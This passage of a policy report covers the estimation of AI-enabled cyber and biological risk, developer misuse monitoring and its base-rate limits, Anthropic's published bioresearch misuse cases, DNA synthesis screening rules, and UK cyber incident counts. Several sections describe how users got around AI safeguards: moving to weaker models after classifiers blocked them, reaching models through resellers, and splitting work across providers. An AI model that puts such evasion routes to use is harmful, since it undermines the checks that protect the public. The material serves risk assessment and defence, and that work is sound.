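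If a developer applies the same safety level to every new model as a precaution, the level no longer shows whether the fifth model is more dangerous than the first. A car's fuel light has a similar limitation. It is useful if the driver stops for petrol, but once it is on, it can't show how much fuel is left. When a risk builds up gradually, most of the increase could come after the warning.

The objection doesn't show that the developers were wrong to add safeguards. Waiting for proof would have meant relying on human trials that were too small to detect moderate effects and often tested older models. But a precautionary decision is a poor measure of risk, so the number of models that have reached a given level would not reliably show how much the risk has grown.

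Developers could make these decisions more informative by publishing the test scores behind them, including scores well above the alarm level, and by maintaining a higher threshold. OpenAI's cyber levels did this to some extent, since the step from High to Critical gave new information about Astra. Developers could also say in advance which results would lead them to lower a model's level. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections for Claude Opus 4 if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

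## How are test scores turned into estimates of harm?

Even complete and accurate test scores would not be enough to estimate the harm from an AI model. If a model solves 55% of a set of hacking puzzles, estimating the harm still requires knowing how many criminals would use it, how well their targets are protected, and how much damage a successful attack would do. Two models with the same score can also pose different risks if one is open-weight and the other runs only on its developer's computers.

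A key risk indicator is a measurable quantity that stands in for a risk, with a level at which people should act. The thickness of lake ice works well because people know roughly how much weight each thickness will bear. An AI model's score on a hacking test could work the same way, but nobody has measured how much damage each score corresponds to, so researchers have to estimate it.

### From a tolerated risk to a pair of limits

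A developer or regulator can start from the harm and work back to the test. They first decide how much risk to tolerate, such as a certain expected loss per year. Someone then builds a risk model, which lists the steps from an AI model's abilities to the harm and estimates how likely each one is. The risk model makes it possible to set the score that counts as dangerous together with the standard that safeguards must meet once an AI model reaches that score.

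Suppose criminals do $100 million of damage a year with one kind of attack, and would do $500 million if they could all freely use an AI model with a certain score. If the tolerated level is $200 million, safeguards have to stop at least three-quarters of the criminals from using the model, because the remaining quarter would add $100 million of the extra $400 million. A developer with only a capability threshold would know when to add safeguards, but not how strong to make them.

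### A risk model for nine kinds of cyberattack

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built risk models for nine kinds of cyberattack, from invoice fraud by an amateur to theft of weapons designs by a state. They favoured attacks that are already common and left out any in which they expected AI to make little difference. For each kind, they estimated yearly risk much as in the general formula, by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage in dollars.

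The estimates started from a baseline in which AI gives attackers almost no help. The baseline figures came from crime statistics, case studies and security companies' reports, mostly from the previous two or three years. AI was much weaker for most of that time. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the Cybench hacking puzzles.

Each attack consists of several stages, and the attacker has to succeed at all of them. Success at one stage often makes success at the next more likely, so Murray and colleagues asked for the chance of completing each stage given success at the one before:

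P(whole attack) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × P(stage 3, given stage 2) × …

This is better than treating the stages as independent, but it still leaves out partial success, so an attacker who steals half the data counts as having failed.

Murray and colleagues considered 24 tests for their key risk indicators and rejected most, often because the tests used multiple-choice questions or relied on another AI model to grade answers. They kept Cybench and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws that people had reported for a reward. Each factor in a risk model depends on one of these two tests.

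No data links scores on these tests to the success of real attacks, so experts had to judge how the two are related. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, nine cybersecurity experts took part in a Delphi study, in which people make estimates, discuss them and then estimate again. Each expert considered ten factors at five levels of AI ability, making 50 sets of estimates. Each set contained a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them.

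Repeating this for all nine scenarios would have taken too much of the experts' time, so Murray and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts, such as a malware analyst and a network defender, and used its answers for every scenario. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

A Bayesian network combines the estimates. It is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows showing which ones depend on which others. Fixing the value of one quantity, such as a test result, updates the probabilities of the others.

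A computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values to get a yearly loss. It repeats this for many thousands of runs. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the experts are. Drawing every value in a run from the same expert keeps a pessimist's high estimates together.

### From a puzzle score to a ransomware bill

Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In the small-company scenario, the criminals also steal data and threaten to publish it. The baseline has ten criminal groups, each making about 200 attacks a year on companies with 75 to 250 employees.

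Nine of the stages can fail, and the chance of completing each one is between 50% and 90%. Together, these probabilities give an attack a 6.4% chance of success. A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery, plus ransom. The ransom averages $165,000, because 30% of victims pay about $550,000 and the rest pay nothing. Murray and colleagues round the total to $800,000 and multiply the four factors to get a baseline loss of $102 million a year.

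To add AI to their risk model, Murray and colleagues had to convert each test score into an estimate of the hardest task an AI model can do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved about 20 of the 37 Cybench puzzles that Anthropic ran. Counting the puzzles it had not tried as failures gave a score of 48%, and they assumed that it could solve the easiest 48% of the full set. Of the puzzles used in their risk model, the hardest in that range had taken the fastest human team 43 minutes.

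The conversion was rougher for BountyBench. They ranked its tasks from 1, the easiest, to 47. The best AI system had solved five tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so they treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had actually solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks.

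The simulated experts then estimated each factor for the best AI of late 2025 and for a future AI that could solve the hardest tasks that the risk model took from both tests. The table shows the results of multiplying their most likely values in the same way as for the baseline.

| | Almost no AI help | Best AI of late 2025 | AI at the top of both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12.0 | 17.7 |
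| Attacks per group each year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Loss per successful attack | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
| Yearly loss | about $100 million | about $260 million | about $590 million |

On this simple calculation, AI from late 2025 multiplies the yearly loss by about 2.5, and AI with top scores on both tests multiplies it by nearly six. The largest part of both increases comes from the higher chance of success. Small improvements at several stages multiply together, even though no single stage becomes dramatically easier.

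In the full simulation, the most likely loss with the AI of late 2025 is $103 million a year, but the 90% range runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion. For AI at the top of both tests, the most likely loss is $196 million, with a range from $30 million to $2.9 billion.

The $102 million baseline is a simple product, while the $103 million is the most common result of a simulation. Several of the estimated ranges extend much further down than up. For example, the most likely chance of getting into the network is 66%, but the range runs from 18% to 93%. Such lopsided ranges pull the simulation's most common result below what a simple product would give. The two figures are close, but that doesn't show AI added nothing, and the table gives a fairer comparison.

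### What rises, and who thinks so

Murray and colleagues found a higher expected loss with the AI of late 2025 than without it in seven of the nine scenarios. The expected loss from amateur invoice fraud rose most, because the simulated experts thought AI could already help research victims and write convincing messages. Expected losses were significantly higher still for AI that scored at the top of both tests.

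No single factor explained the increases in every scenario. The chance of success rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and the total number of attacks rose in most. An increase in attacks per attacker was never the main cause. The simulated experts expected criminals to limit their number of attacks because each extra one takes equipment and adds to the risk of arrest.

AI might also let attackers choose bigger targets, and the results on this were mixed. As AI improved, more groups attacked small companies, but the number attacking large ones changed little. For power companies and similar infrastructure, the number of attackers targeting large sites grew relative to the number targeting small ones, though successful attacks on large sites increased less.

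The expected loss fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts said this was partly because current AI might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But part of the fall probably came from the method. If an attack usually costs $1 million but has a 1% chance of costing $1 billion, its average cost is about $11 million. An estimator who leaves out the rare case will put the average at $1 million, and the risk will seem to have dropped. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which can produce this effect.

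Human and simulated experts can be compared only on ransomware against small companies, the one scenario both groups assessed. Their probability estimates differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, where the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. The human experts also expected a much larger rise in total losses, in some cases more than ten times the rise the simulated experts expected.

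Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth. The human experts made some odd estimates, including one that put a factor at a third of its baseline value after attackers gained AI. The simulated experts sometimes predicted that a more capable AI would help attackers less. In the ransomware scenario, their most likely estimate of the share of victims who pay rises from 30% to 34% with the AI of late 2025, then falls back to 30% with the more capable AI. If the human experts are right, the results for the other eight scenarios may be too low, because they come entirely from simulated experts.

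Two other assumptions probably make the estimates too high. Murray and colleagues assume that every attacker can use the AI without safeguards and that defenders don't improve their protection. They justify the first assumption by noting that people can still get round the safeguards on frontier models. They make the second because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders.

### Should limits apply to risk or to ability?

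Most developers use capability thresholds, which are easier to apply because a laboratory can run a test in days and other groups can repeat it. Several firms map possible attacks before they choose their tests, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), so these thresholds also involve some thinking about harm. But a developer can map attacks without stating how much damage it expects.

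A risk threshold sets a limit on harm. For example, the limit might be that AI must not add more than $300 million a year to losses from ransomware. Murray and colleagues prefer such limits because harm is what ultimately matters, and because developers who measure only ability cannot show that their safeguards are sufficient. A risk threshold also accounts for factors that a test score misses, such as whether a model is open-weight or whether its likely victims have improved their defences.

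Risk thresholds also deal better with a slow build-up, because a limit on total expected harm counts the small increases from many releases together.

The main weakness of a risk threshold is that nobody can measure risk well enough to enforce it. Suppose a regulator set a limit of $500 million a year for the small-company scenario. The simple calculation gives about $260 million for the AI of late 2025, which is under the limit, but the simulation's 90% range runs from far below the limit to more than three times the limit. Using equally reasonable assumptions, a developer could estimate that its model was under the limit and a critic that it was over.

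For now, it makes more sense to use risk to set capability thresholds, and then to act on those thresholds. In the same example, the $500 million limit falls between the two levels of AI ability in the table, so a regulator could look for a test result between those levels and require safeguards at that point. Developers would then have a clear rule, and the regulator would have a published reason for it, which it could revise if losses were higher or lower than expected.

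### Can anyone check the guesses?

One objection to risk models is that they make guesses look like measurements. Murray and colleagues report the most likely yearly loss from ransomware to a hundredth of a cent, although the top of their 90% range is about 200 times the bottom. They say nobody should use their exact numbers to make decisions yet. But a single figure is easy to quote without its range, and readers may trust it more than they would trust an expert who said only "probably worse".

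The baseline is uncertain too, because criminals don't report failed attacks. Murray and colleagues estimated the number of attacks per group in three ways, got 150, 350 and 400, and settled on 200. Their one check compares the result with total ransom payments. If every ransomware criminal earned as much as those in their scenario, victims worldwide would pay about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, had counted $813 million in 2024. The two figures are reasonably close, but errors in the separate factors could have cancelled out. The check also covers only the baseline without AI, so it doesn't test the estimated effect of AI, which most needs checking.

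One of the two tests, Cybench, had also become too easy by mid-2026, so the parts of the risk model that depend on it could hardly distinguish the newest AI models from one another. In the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about the method on the forum LessWrong, a reader doubted that test scores were very informative about the impact of Claude Mythos Preview. A team member agreed that relying on two tests was probably the main limitation, and said the team was adding simulated networks, records of how AI models behave in tests, and reports of real incidents.

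The reader also suggested that describing an AI model to experts and asking them directly how much it would help an attacker would be better. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* takes a similar approach. Worms are malicious programs that spread between computers by themselves. GovAI asked experts how much damage worms would do in 2026, and how their answers would change if a particular AI capability became widely available. With the capability widely available, the median estimate of the chance that at least one worm attack would cause $10 billion or more in damage roughly tripled. Median expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The sample was small, and GovAI stresses that the estimates are very uncertain.

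GovAI's question about a $10 billion attack also bears more directly on catastrophe than an average loss does. A certain loss of $100 million a year has the same average as a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of losing $100 billion, but only the second could be a catastrophe. Murray and colleagues estimate averages, and they acknowledge that their method captures rare, extreme losses poorly.

Direct questions also have a weakness, as a much broader survey shows. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. On average, the experts gave 18 of these risks, including weapons and cyberattacks, at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe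 by late 2030 would be at least 85%.

The risks overlap, so the true combined figure could be much lower, and Saeri and colleagues describe the answers as beliefs rather than real-world frequencies. The experts gave written reasons, but the survey doesn't break the 10% figure for cyberattacks into steps. If a critic thinks the figure is far too high, it is hard to tell whether the critic disagrees about the number of attackers, their chance of success or the damage they would do.

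The best argument for an explicit risk model is that outsiders can correct it. Murray and colleagues published their assumptions so that other experts could identify where they disagree. If the model assumes that ransomware groups make 200 attacks a year and a police investigator knows they make 400, anyone can change that number and see the baseline loss double. A developer that decides its AI model is safe enough to release is also guessing about attackers and damage, but outsiders can't correct those guesses if the developer doesn't share them.

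Researchers still need evidence to correct a guess after writing it down. For some factors, they could get it by comparing people who attempt the same task with and without AI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a RAND study by Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), makes this kind of comparison for hacking. But nobody can run a realistic study of this kind on a state's best hackers.

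Murray and colleagues point out that reliable risk estimates for nuclear power and aviation also took decades to develop, partly by learning from failures. Estimates for ransomware could improve in the same way, because there are enough attacks each year to show whether a forecast was badly wrong. There is no such record for an engineered epidemic or a long failure of several power grids, so a risk model for either would have to rely on evidence about the separate steps, and its estimate of the final harm would still depend largely on judgement.

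## Can suspicious use of models and materials be spotted before an attack?

Someone who plans a biological attack may have to ask questions, order materials and find equipment long before anyone falls ill. An AI developer might notice the questions, and a company that makes DNA might notice the order. These traces would be better evidence of misuse than a model's test score, because they show what people are trying to do. But vaccine researchers ask similar questions and place similar orders, and there are far more of them than attackers.

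### How developers watch for misuse

The first check is usually a classifier, a program that sorts messages by how dangerous they look. It can block a request or pass it to a weaker model. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* reports that Anthropic's leading model, Fable, passes most requests about biology and chemistry to an older model, Opus 4.8. If the classifier flags a legitimate request by mistake, the user gets a worse answer or none, which is annoying but much less serious than a false accusation. Developers can therefore let the classifier act on weak evidence.

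A single message often gives too little context. A request to tidy up virus data is ordinary, but it may look suspicious if the account is connected to others the developer has already banned. So reviewers look at an account's whole history. If they are still worried, investigators can search for linked accounts, ban them, and warn other developers or the authorities.

Anthropic banned 832 accounts that it studied for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found them through automated safeguards and investigations. The number of attackers could be lower or higher, since one person can open several accounts and some attackers may have gone unnoticed.

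Another approach is to check specialists in advance and give them access to model capabilities that ordinary users don't get. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have trusted access programmes of this kind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested building on the rules that drug companies already follow when they handle dangerous biological material. That would suit a large drug company better than an independent researcher, who may not work under such rules.

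### A hundred attackers among 100 million users

Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot, and 100 of them want to misuse it. A filter that catches 95% of the malicious users and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others would flag 95 malicious users and about 100,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one in 1,000 flagged users would be malicious. Reviewing each flagged account for ten minutes would take one full-time person about eight years.

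This is the base-rate problem. When malicious users are very rare, even a tiny error rate among everyone else produces far more false alarms than true ones. A second, independent check helps a great deal. In this example, it still flags 90% of the malicious users left after the first check, but only 0.1% of the innocent ones.

| | Malicious users | Innocent users | Share who are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
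| Everyone | 100 | about 100 million | 0.0001% |
| After the first check | 95 | about 100,000 | 0.1% |
| After both checks | about 86 | about 100 | 46% |

Investigators could examine 186 accounts by hand. But the two checks have missed 14 malicious users, and a developer that reported all 186 users to the police would accuse about 100 innocent people.

The second check works this well only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If both react to the same technical words, they will flag the same virologists. A second check that also flagged 20% of the innocent users flagged by the first would leave 20,000 of them. A better second check would use different information, such as whether the person works in a laboratory.

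The error rate also has to be calculated per user rather than per message. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of innocent messages, and its errors were independent, someone who sent 100 innocent messages would have almost a 10% chance of being flagged at least once. If every user sent that many, the filter would flag about 9.5 million innocent people.

Developers can reduce false alarms by checking a smaller group. If all 100 malicious users were among the million people who asked about advanced biology, the first filter would flag 95 of them and only about 1,000 innocent users. Trusted access has a similar effect because it limits the most sensitive work to a group small enough to examine closely.

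Nobody knows how many malicious users there are, so a developer can test its filter on invented conversations but can't tell what share of real cases it catches. Finding 86 malicious users would be a good result if there were 100, but a poor one if there were 10,000.

### Five cases that Anthropic found

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish such evidence from its own platform. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. It withholds their names, institutions and countries.

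| Who used Claude | Purpose | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists on a reseller's platform | Grant application to alter the chikungunya virus | Blocked the requests |
| A researcher outside the United States | Planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Limited the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| A customer of another reseller | Grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Allowed it |
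| A researcher with state support | Collecting venom molecules and designing new versions | Largely allowed it |
| A researcher in a national programme | Redesigning toxins and writing progress reports | Largely allowed it |

The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. Chikungunya is a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain for weeks or months. The application proposed gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger property. The applicants seemed to be civilian scientists, but the work was to take place at a military institute.

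Neither fact proved anything, but together they led Anthropic to investigate. It found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in places where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, and informed the authorities and other affected developers. The platform's operator regained access within days.

The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Labels in the data suggested that the research group probably had physical samples of the virus. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher used older or smaller ones. Anthropic estimates that the uplift was limited because these models gave mainly clerical help with analysing data and planning studies.

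In the orthopoxvirus case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, including the main hypothesis and the experimental design. The classifier allowed it because the project aimed to weaken a virus. The same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the property that makes the virus dangerous.

The venom project's stated aim was to find painkillers and other medicines, but its collection also included molecules that cause paralysis. In the toxin case, the researcher told Claude to be vague in quarterly reports about the identities of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins. This looks suspicious, but scientists sometimes have ordinary reasons to be vague about unpublished work.

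Anthropic could not establish intent in any of the cases because the same research could lead to a medicine or a weapon. It could read some of the conversations but could not inspect the laboratories or learn what the funders planned to do with the results. The scientists may not have known the funders' plans either. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

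Anthropic adds that users who openly state malice are often unsophisticated, so a filter that looks for threats or confessions will be least useful against the most capable people. Anthropic instead designed its classifier to stop novices from getting information about known weapons with catastrophic potential. The classifier mostly let the venom and toxin projects continue, as intended, because they involved experts working on new molecules.

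Anthropic banned the accounts behind those two projects for using Claude from places where it isn't available. Proving that someone broke this rule is much easier than proving that they are planning a weapon. But the rule doesn't protect against a malicious scientist in a country where Claude is available.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. Even in this narrowed search, most of the roughly 35 research efforts it found were ordinary civilian science.

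The five cases show that scientists doing sensitive work want access to these models and that some will break the rules to get it. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they can't be used to estimate how common this is, and outsiders can't check its account while the details remain secret. Anthropic uses the cases to argue for trusted access, which it already offers, but its reasoning is sound. If a vaccine researcher and an attacker can ask the same question, a developer has to know something about the person asking.

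### Screening orders for DNA

An attacker who gets good advice from a chatbot may still need genetic material. Laboratories often order custom DNA from specialised companies. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes how these companies screen orders. They compare the ordered sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, check whether the customer is suspicious, and then fulfil, delay or reject the order.

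Checking the customer as well as the ordered sequence helps with the base-rate problem. Most people who order part of a dangerous virus probably have a good reason, such as developing a vaccine. The customer check uses different information, so it can clear many orders that the sequence check flags.

A database of known threats is less useful against new ones. The biological design models that generated working phage genomes could in principle propose a harmful sequence that doesn't resemble anything on a list. In the United States, the screening standard was due to change on 13 October 2026 to cover sequences with dangerous functions. Predicting what an unfamiliar sequence will do is much harder than comparing it with a list, which is routine. Less than two weeks before the change, Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance had still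 not appeared.

On 5 November, the White House replaced the framework behind that standard. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that, under the new policy, researchers who receive federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. The same applies to benchtop synthesisers, machines that make genetic material in the customer's own laboratory.

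Certified suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. They must also screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, suppliers checked sequences in stretches of 200 nucleotides under the 2024 framework.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, will test suppliers and their screening software instead of relying on companies' own assurances. The software will send reports of flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. Benchtop machines must not run any job that the software hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years.

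#### Who has to screen?

The American screening requirement covers federally funded researchers, but private companies, privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. NTI notes that suppliers serving both groups may decide to screen everyone, but nothing requires them to. The policy takes effect in stages and won't be in full force until October 2027.

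*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report, relays several other criticisms that experts gave the journal *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called the policy a worthwhile start but found some of its key wording vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that it applies only in the United States and only to new benchtop machines. Suppliers may offer to buy back machines already in laboratories, but they don't have to. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work it has to do in a short time.

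American law could close the gap for private buyers. Both chambers of Congress have bipartisan bills on screening. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, one of them, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would require screening by every supplier with American customers and add audits and tests with simulated attackers. In mid-November, NTI was still urging Congress to combine the bills and pass them in its next term.

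In August 2026, The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reported that ministers were considering a law. At the time, Britain had only voluntary guidance, published in 2024. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, also discusses initiatives in the European Union and New Zealand. She argues that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to follow them to sell to American customers.

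Foreign suppliers can also choose not to serve that market. ChinaTalk reports that about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China and warns that customers could send their orders to whichever country has the weakest rules. It recommends that the United States and China discuss screening in their AI talks, which is a modest request because neither would have to slow down its AI companies.

That may also help explain why AI executives support the idea. In June, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei joined scientists and former officials in calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Companies that make DNA would bear most of the cost of such a law. But major American DNA companies have also endorsed a law for the whole market, because those that already screen have to compete with others that save money by not screening.

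*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) proposes two measurable goals for 2030. More than 80% of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, and 90% would correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even then, up to a fifth of suppliers might not screen properly, and an attacker would look for one of them. Another goal is therefore to keep attackers from finding out which suppliers are likely to let an order through.

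### Could harmless signs form a pattern?

RAND (2026) published a strategy in August that combines nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. They fall into four groups:

- Three limit access to dangerous information and AI tools, including through safeguards for open models and managed access to sensitive systems.
- One extends the screening of products and customers to more of the materials that a weapon would require.
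- Three aim to deter attackers through early warning of outbreaks, better ways to identify who is responsible, and a faster response.
- Two detect misuse, by monitoring how people use AI models in real time and by sharing warning signs between companies, agencies and governments.

RAND expects different measures to work against different attackers. A lone attacker with little money may give up if they can't get materials or information. A state programme can often find another route, so it may be easier to discourage by raising its costs or its chance of getting caught.

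In a RAND (2026) podcast, lead author Steph Guerra said the strategy focuses on events at least ten times as large as the COVID-19 pandemic, which caused about 7 million confirmed deaths. She also said an attacker can get past any single layer of defense. Someone who deceives a DNA company might still have asked a chatbot revealing questions, but the DNA company and the chatbot company would have to compare what they know to connect the two.

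RAND argues for pooling information because signs that look harmless separately can form a warning when someone sees them together. Suppose a million people buy laboratory supplies, and three warning signs each appear in 1,000 innocent buyers: unusual questions to a chatbot, a flagged DNA order, and a delivery address with no known laboratory. If the signs are unrelated, an innocent buyer has a one-in-a-billion chance of showing all three, so looking for all three together would probably produce no false alarms among the million buyers.

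Some signs go together for innocent reasons. A virologist who asks about a virus is also more likely to order part of it. If the same 1,000 virologists show both signs, combining them removes no false alarms. Adding a third sign, delivery to an address that isn't a laboratory, could reduce the list to about one person, because most virologists have a laboratory. Pooling is therefore most useful when it combines signs that rarely occur together in legitimate work.

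*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) recommends checking AI tools' records before a company makes DNA to order. A supplier could then consider how someone designed a sequence as well as what it resembles. But design tools would have to keep records that suppliers could trust, and many biological tools are open for anyone to run.

In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra says she worries more about open biological tools and data than about the private ones drug companies use, because those companies already restrict access. She suggests giving only legitimate scientists access to the data that would be most useful for a weapon. But open data also help scientists find treatments, and every extra application form slows some of them down.

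RAND warns that some of its measures would take years to build and test, and that several would lose their effect if the United States acted alone. The strategy is a plan, so there is no evidence yet of how much the nine measures together would reduce the risk.

### Privacy, competition and the law

A developer can review only the conversations it has kept. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a note from a law firm, says Anthropic keeps queries to Fable for 30 days so that it can detect misuse. Those queries may include a company's trade secrets or a patient's medical details. Keeping them longer would help investigators notice slow projects but would also expose more private information if someone stole the records.

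Thirty days is short compared with the time needed to prepare the most serious attacks. If an attacker needed a year, investigators could see only about a twelfth of the conversations at any time, unless something had led them to keep the account's records for longer. Sharing records between companies would reduce privacy further, since innocent people would appear in more databases and might never learn why a supplier had refused their order.

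Competition creates two problems. Competition law limits what rivals may tell one another, because shared customer information can help them divide up a market. Companies could reduce this risk by sharing only narrow signs of misuse, perhaps through an independent body. The commercial problem is harder to solve. A developer that blocks many biology questions may lose legitimate customers to a competitor that blocks fewer, along with anyone who has something to hide.

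Lawmakers also have to decide who reports what to whom. Under the new American DNA policy, flagged orders are reported to federal authorities, while Anthropic decides for itself which findings to share and with whom. A legal duty to report suspicious conversations would be more consistent, but it would be dangerous to set the standard too low. In the base-rate example, if developers had to report everyone the first filter flagged, the police would receive about 100,000 names, nearly all of innocent people. Reporting across borders is harder still, because privacy laws differ and a foreign government might use the information against an innocent scientist.

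### Where monitoring can't see

The largest gap in monitoring is open-weight models, because their developers never see what private users ask. Local models also limit what bans can achieve. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to help build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system ran on local models and kept working without Claude.

People can also spread their work across several providers so that none sees all of it, which takes no special skill. The Irish Times describes University of Cambridge research that found Boko Haram militants had used AI tools from five developers, including to design explosive devices. If each company saw only a few questions, each may have had too little evidence to act.

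Resold access hides who is using a model. In two of Anthropic's five cases, the scientists reached the company's models through a reseller. The reseller in the orthopoxvirus case served more than a dozen unrelated customers, so reviewing the whole account mixed their conversations together. The NCSC has seen the same combination of open-weight models and illegal resellers in cyberattacks.

These gaps make the number of detected cases hard to interpret. If a developer bans fewer people next year, its safeguards may have discouraged attackers, or attackers may have moved to models that nobody monitors. An increase could mean more misuse or better investigators. Developers could make the numbers more informative by publishing how many accounts they checked, how they checked them, and how many test cases their filters caught. The figures would still cover only people who use monitored models,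 who will probably make up a smaller share of users as open-weight models become more capable.

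## Can counts of attacks and outbreaks show the trend?

When ransomware shuts down a hospital's computers, the staff notice no matter which AI model the attacker used. Counts of harm can therefore include attacks by people whom no AI developer could monitor. These counts are lagging indicators, but they might still show whether the risk is growing, depending mainly on how common the harm is. Britain records hundreds of serious cyber incidents each year, but there is no modern record of a deliberate epidemic that killed millions.

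### Why did Britain's count fall?

The NCSC picks out the reported cyberattacks that need its support and grades them by severity. It calls those in the top three categories nationally significant. The NCSC's *Annual Review 2024* (2024) counted 89 of these. The number rose to 204 a year later, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025), and then fell to 80, according to ITPro.

| Year to the end of August | Reports | Incidents needing support | Nationally significant | Share of supported incidents |
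|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,957 | 430 | 89 | 21% |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 | 48% |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 | 24% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the fall. If incidents happened independently and at the same rate in both years, a gap as wide as the one between 204 and 80 would occur less than once in a trillion. Incidents sometimes cluster because many attackers use the same flaw at once. CPO Magazine's *UK NCSC Annual Report* (2025) reports that three software flaws were behind 29 incidents in the 2025 figures. But even if every incident had come in a cluster of ten, leaving 20 clusters to compare with 8, a gap that wide would occur only about 4% of the time.

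The difference between 89 and 80, however, could easily be chance. The unusual year is 2025, so asking why that count was so high is as reasonable as asking why the next one was so low.

There is no public sign that the NCSC changed its definition. Infosecurity Magazine compares the 204 directly with the earlier 89, and neither ITPro nor techUK mentions a new definition in 2026. But staff can apply the same definition more or less strictly, and the figures are consistent with this. Between 2025 and 2026, the number of reports rose by 6%, while the share that needed support fell from 25% to 18%. Most of the fall in nationally significant incidents happened at the grading stage, where the share of supported incidents given that grade halved.

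Several things could have contributed:

- **Better defences.** According to techUK, certifications under Cyber Essentials, a basic security standard, rose by almost 20%, and enrolment in the NCSC's Early Warning service rose by 52%. A company that removes malware after a warning may never become a serious incident.
- **Fewer widely exploited flaws.** This can explain only part of the fall. Even if all 29 clustered incidents were nationally significant, 175 others remain in the 2025 count.
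- **Smaller victims.** Attackers may have turned to organisations whose failure would not matter nationally.
- **Hidden attacks.** Spies who stay unnoticed never enter the count, and a company can hire private help without telling the NCSC.
- **Stricter grading.** Staff may have given similar incidents lower grades than they did the year before.

The NCSC could test the last explanation by asking staff to regrade a sample of old incidents with the dates hidden. The yearly totals aren't enough to tell the other explanations apart.

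The fall is evidence against the claim that AI had already caused a large increase in serious cyber harm in Britain by the end of August 2026, when the count stops. It doesn't show that AI was making attacks less dangerous. The grades measure how much harm an incident did, whatever tools the attacker used, so AI could have helped attackers while better defences more than made up for it. The count also doesn't cover the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported from September.

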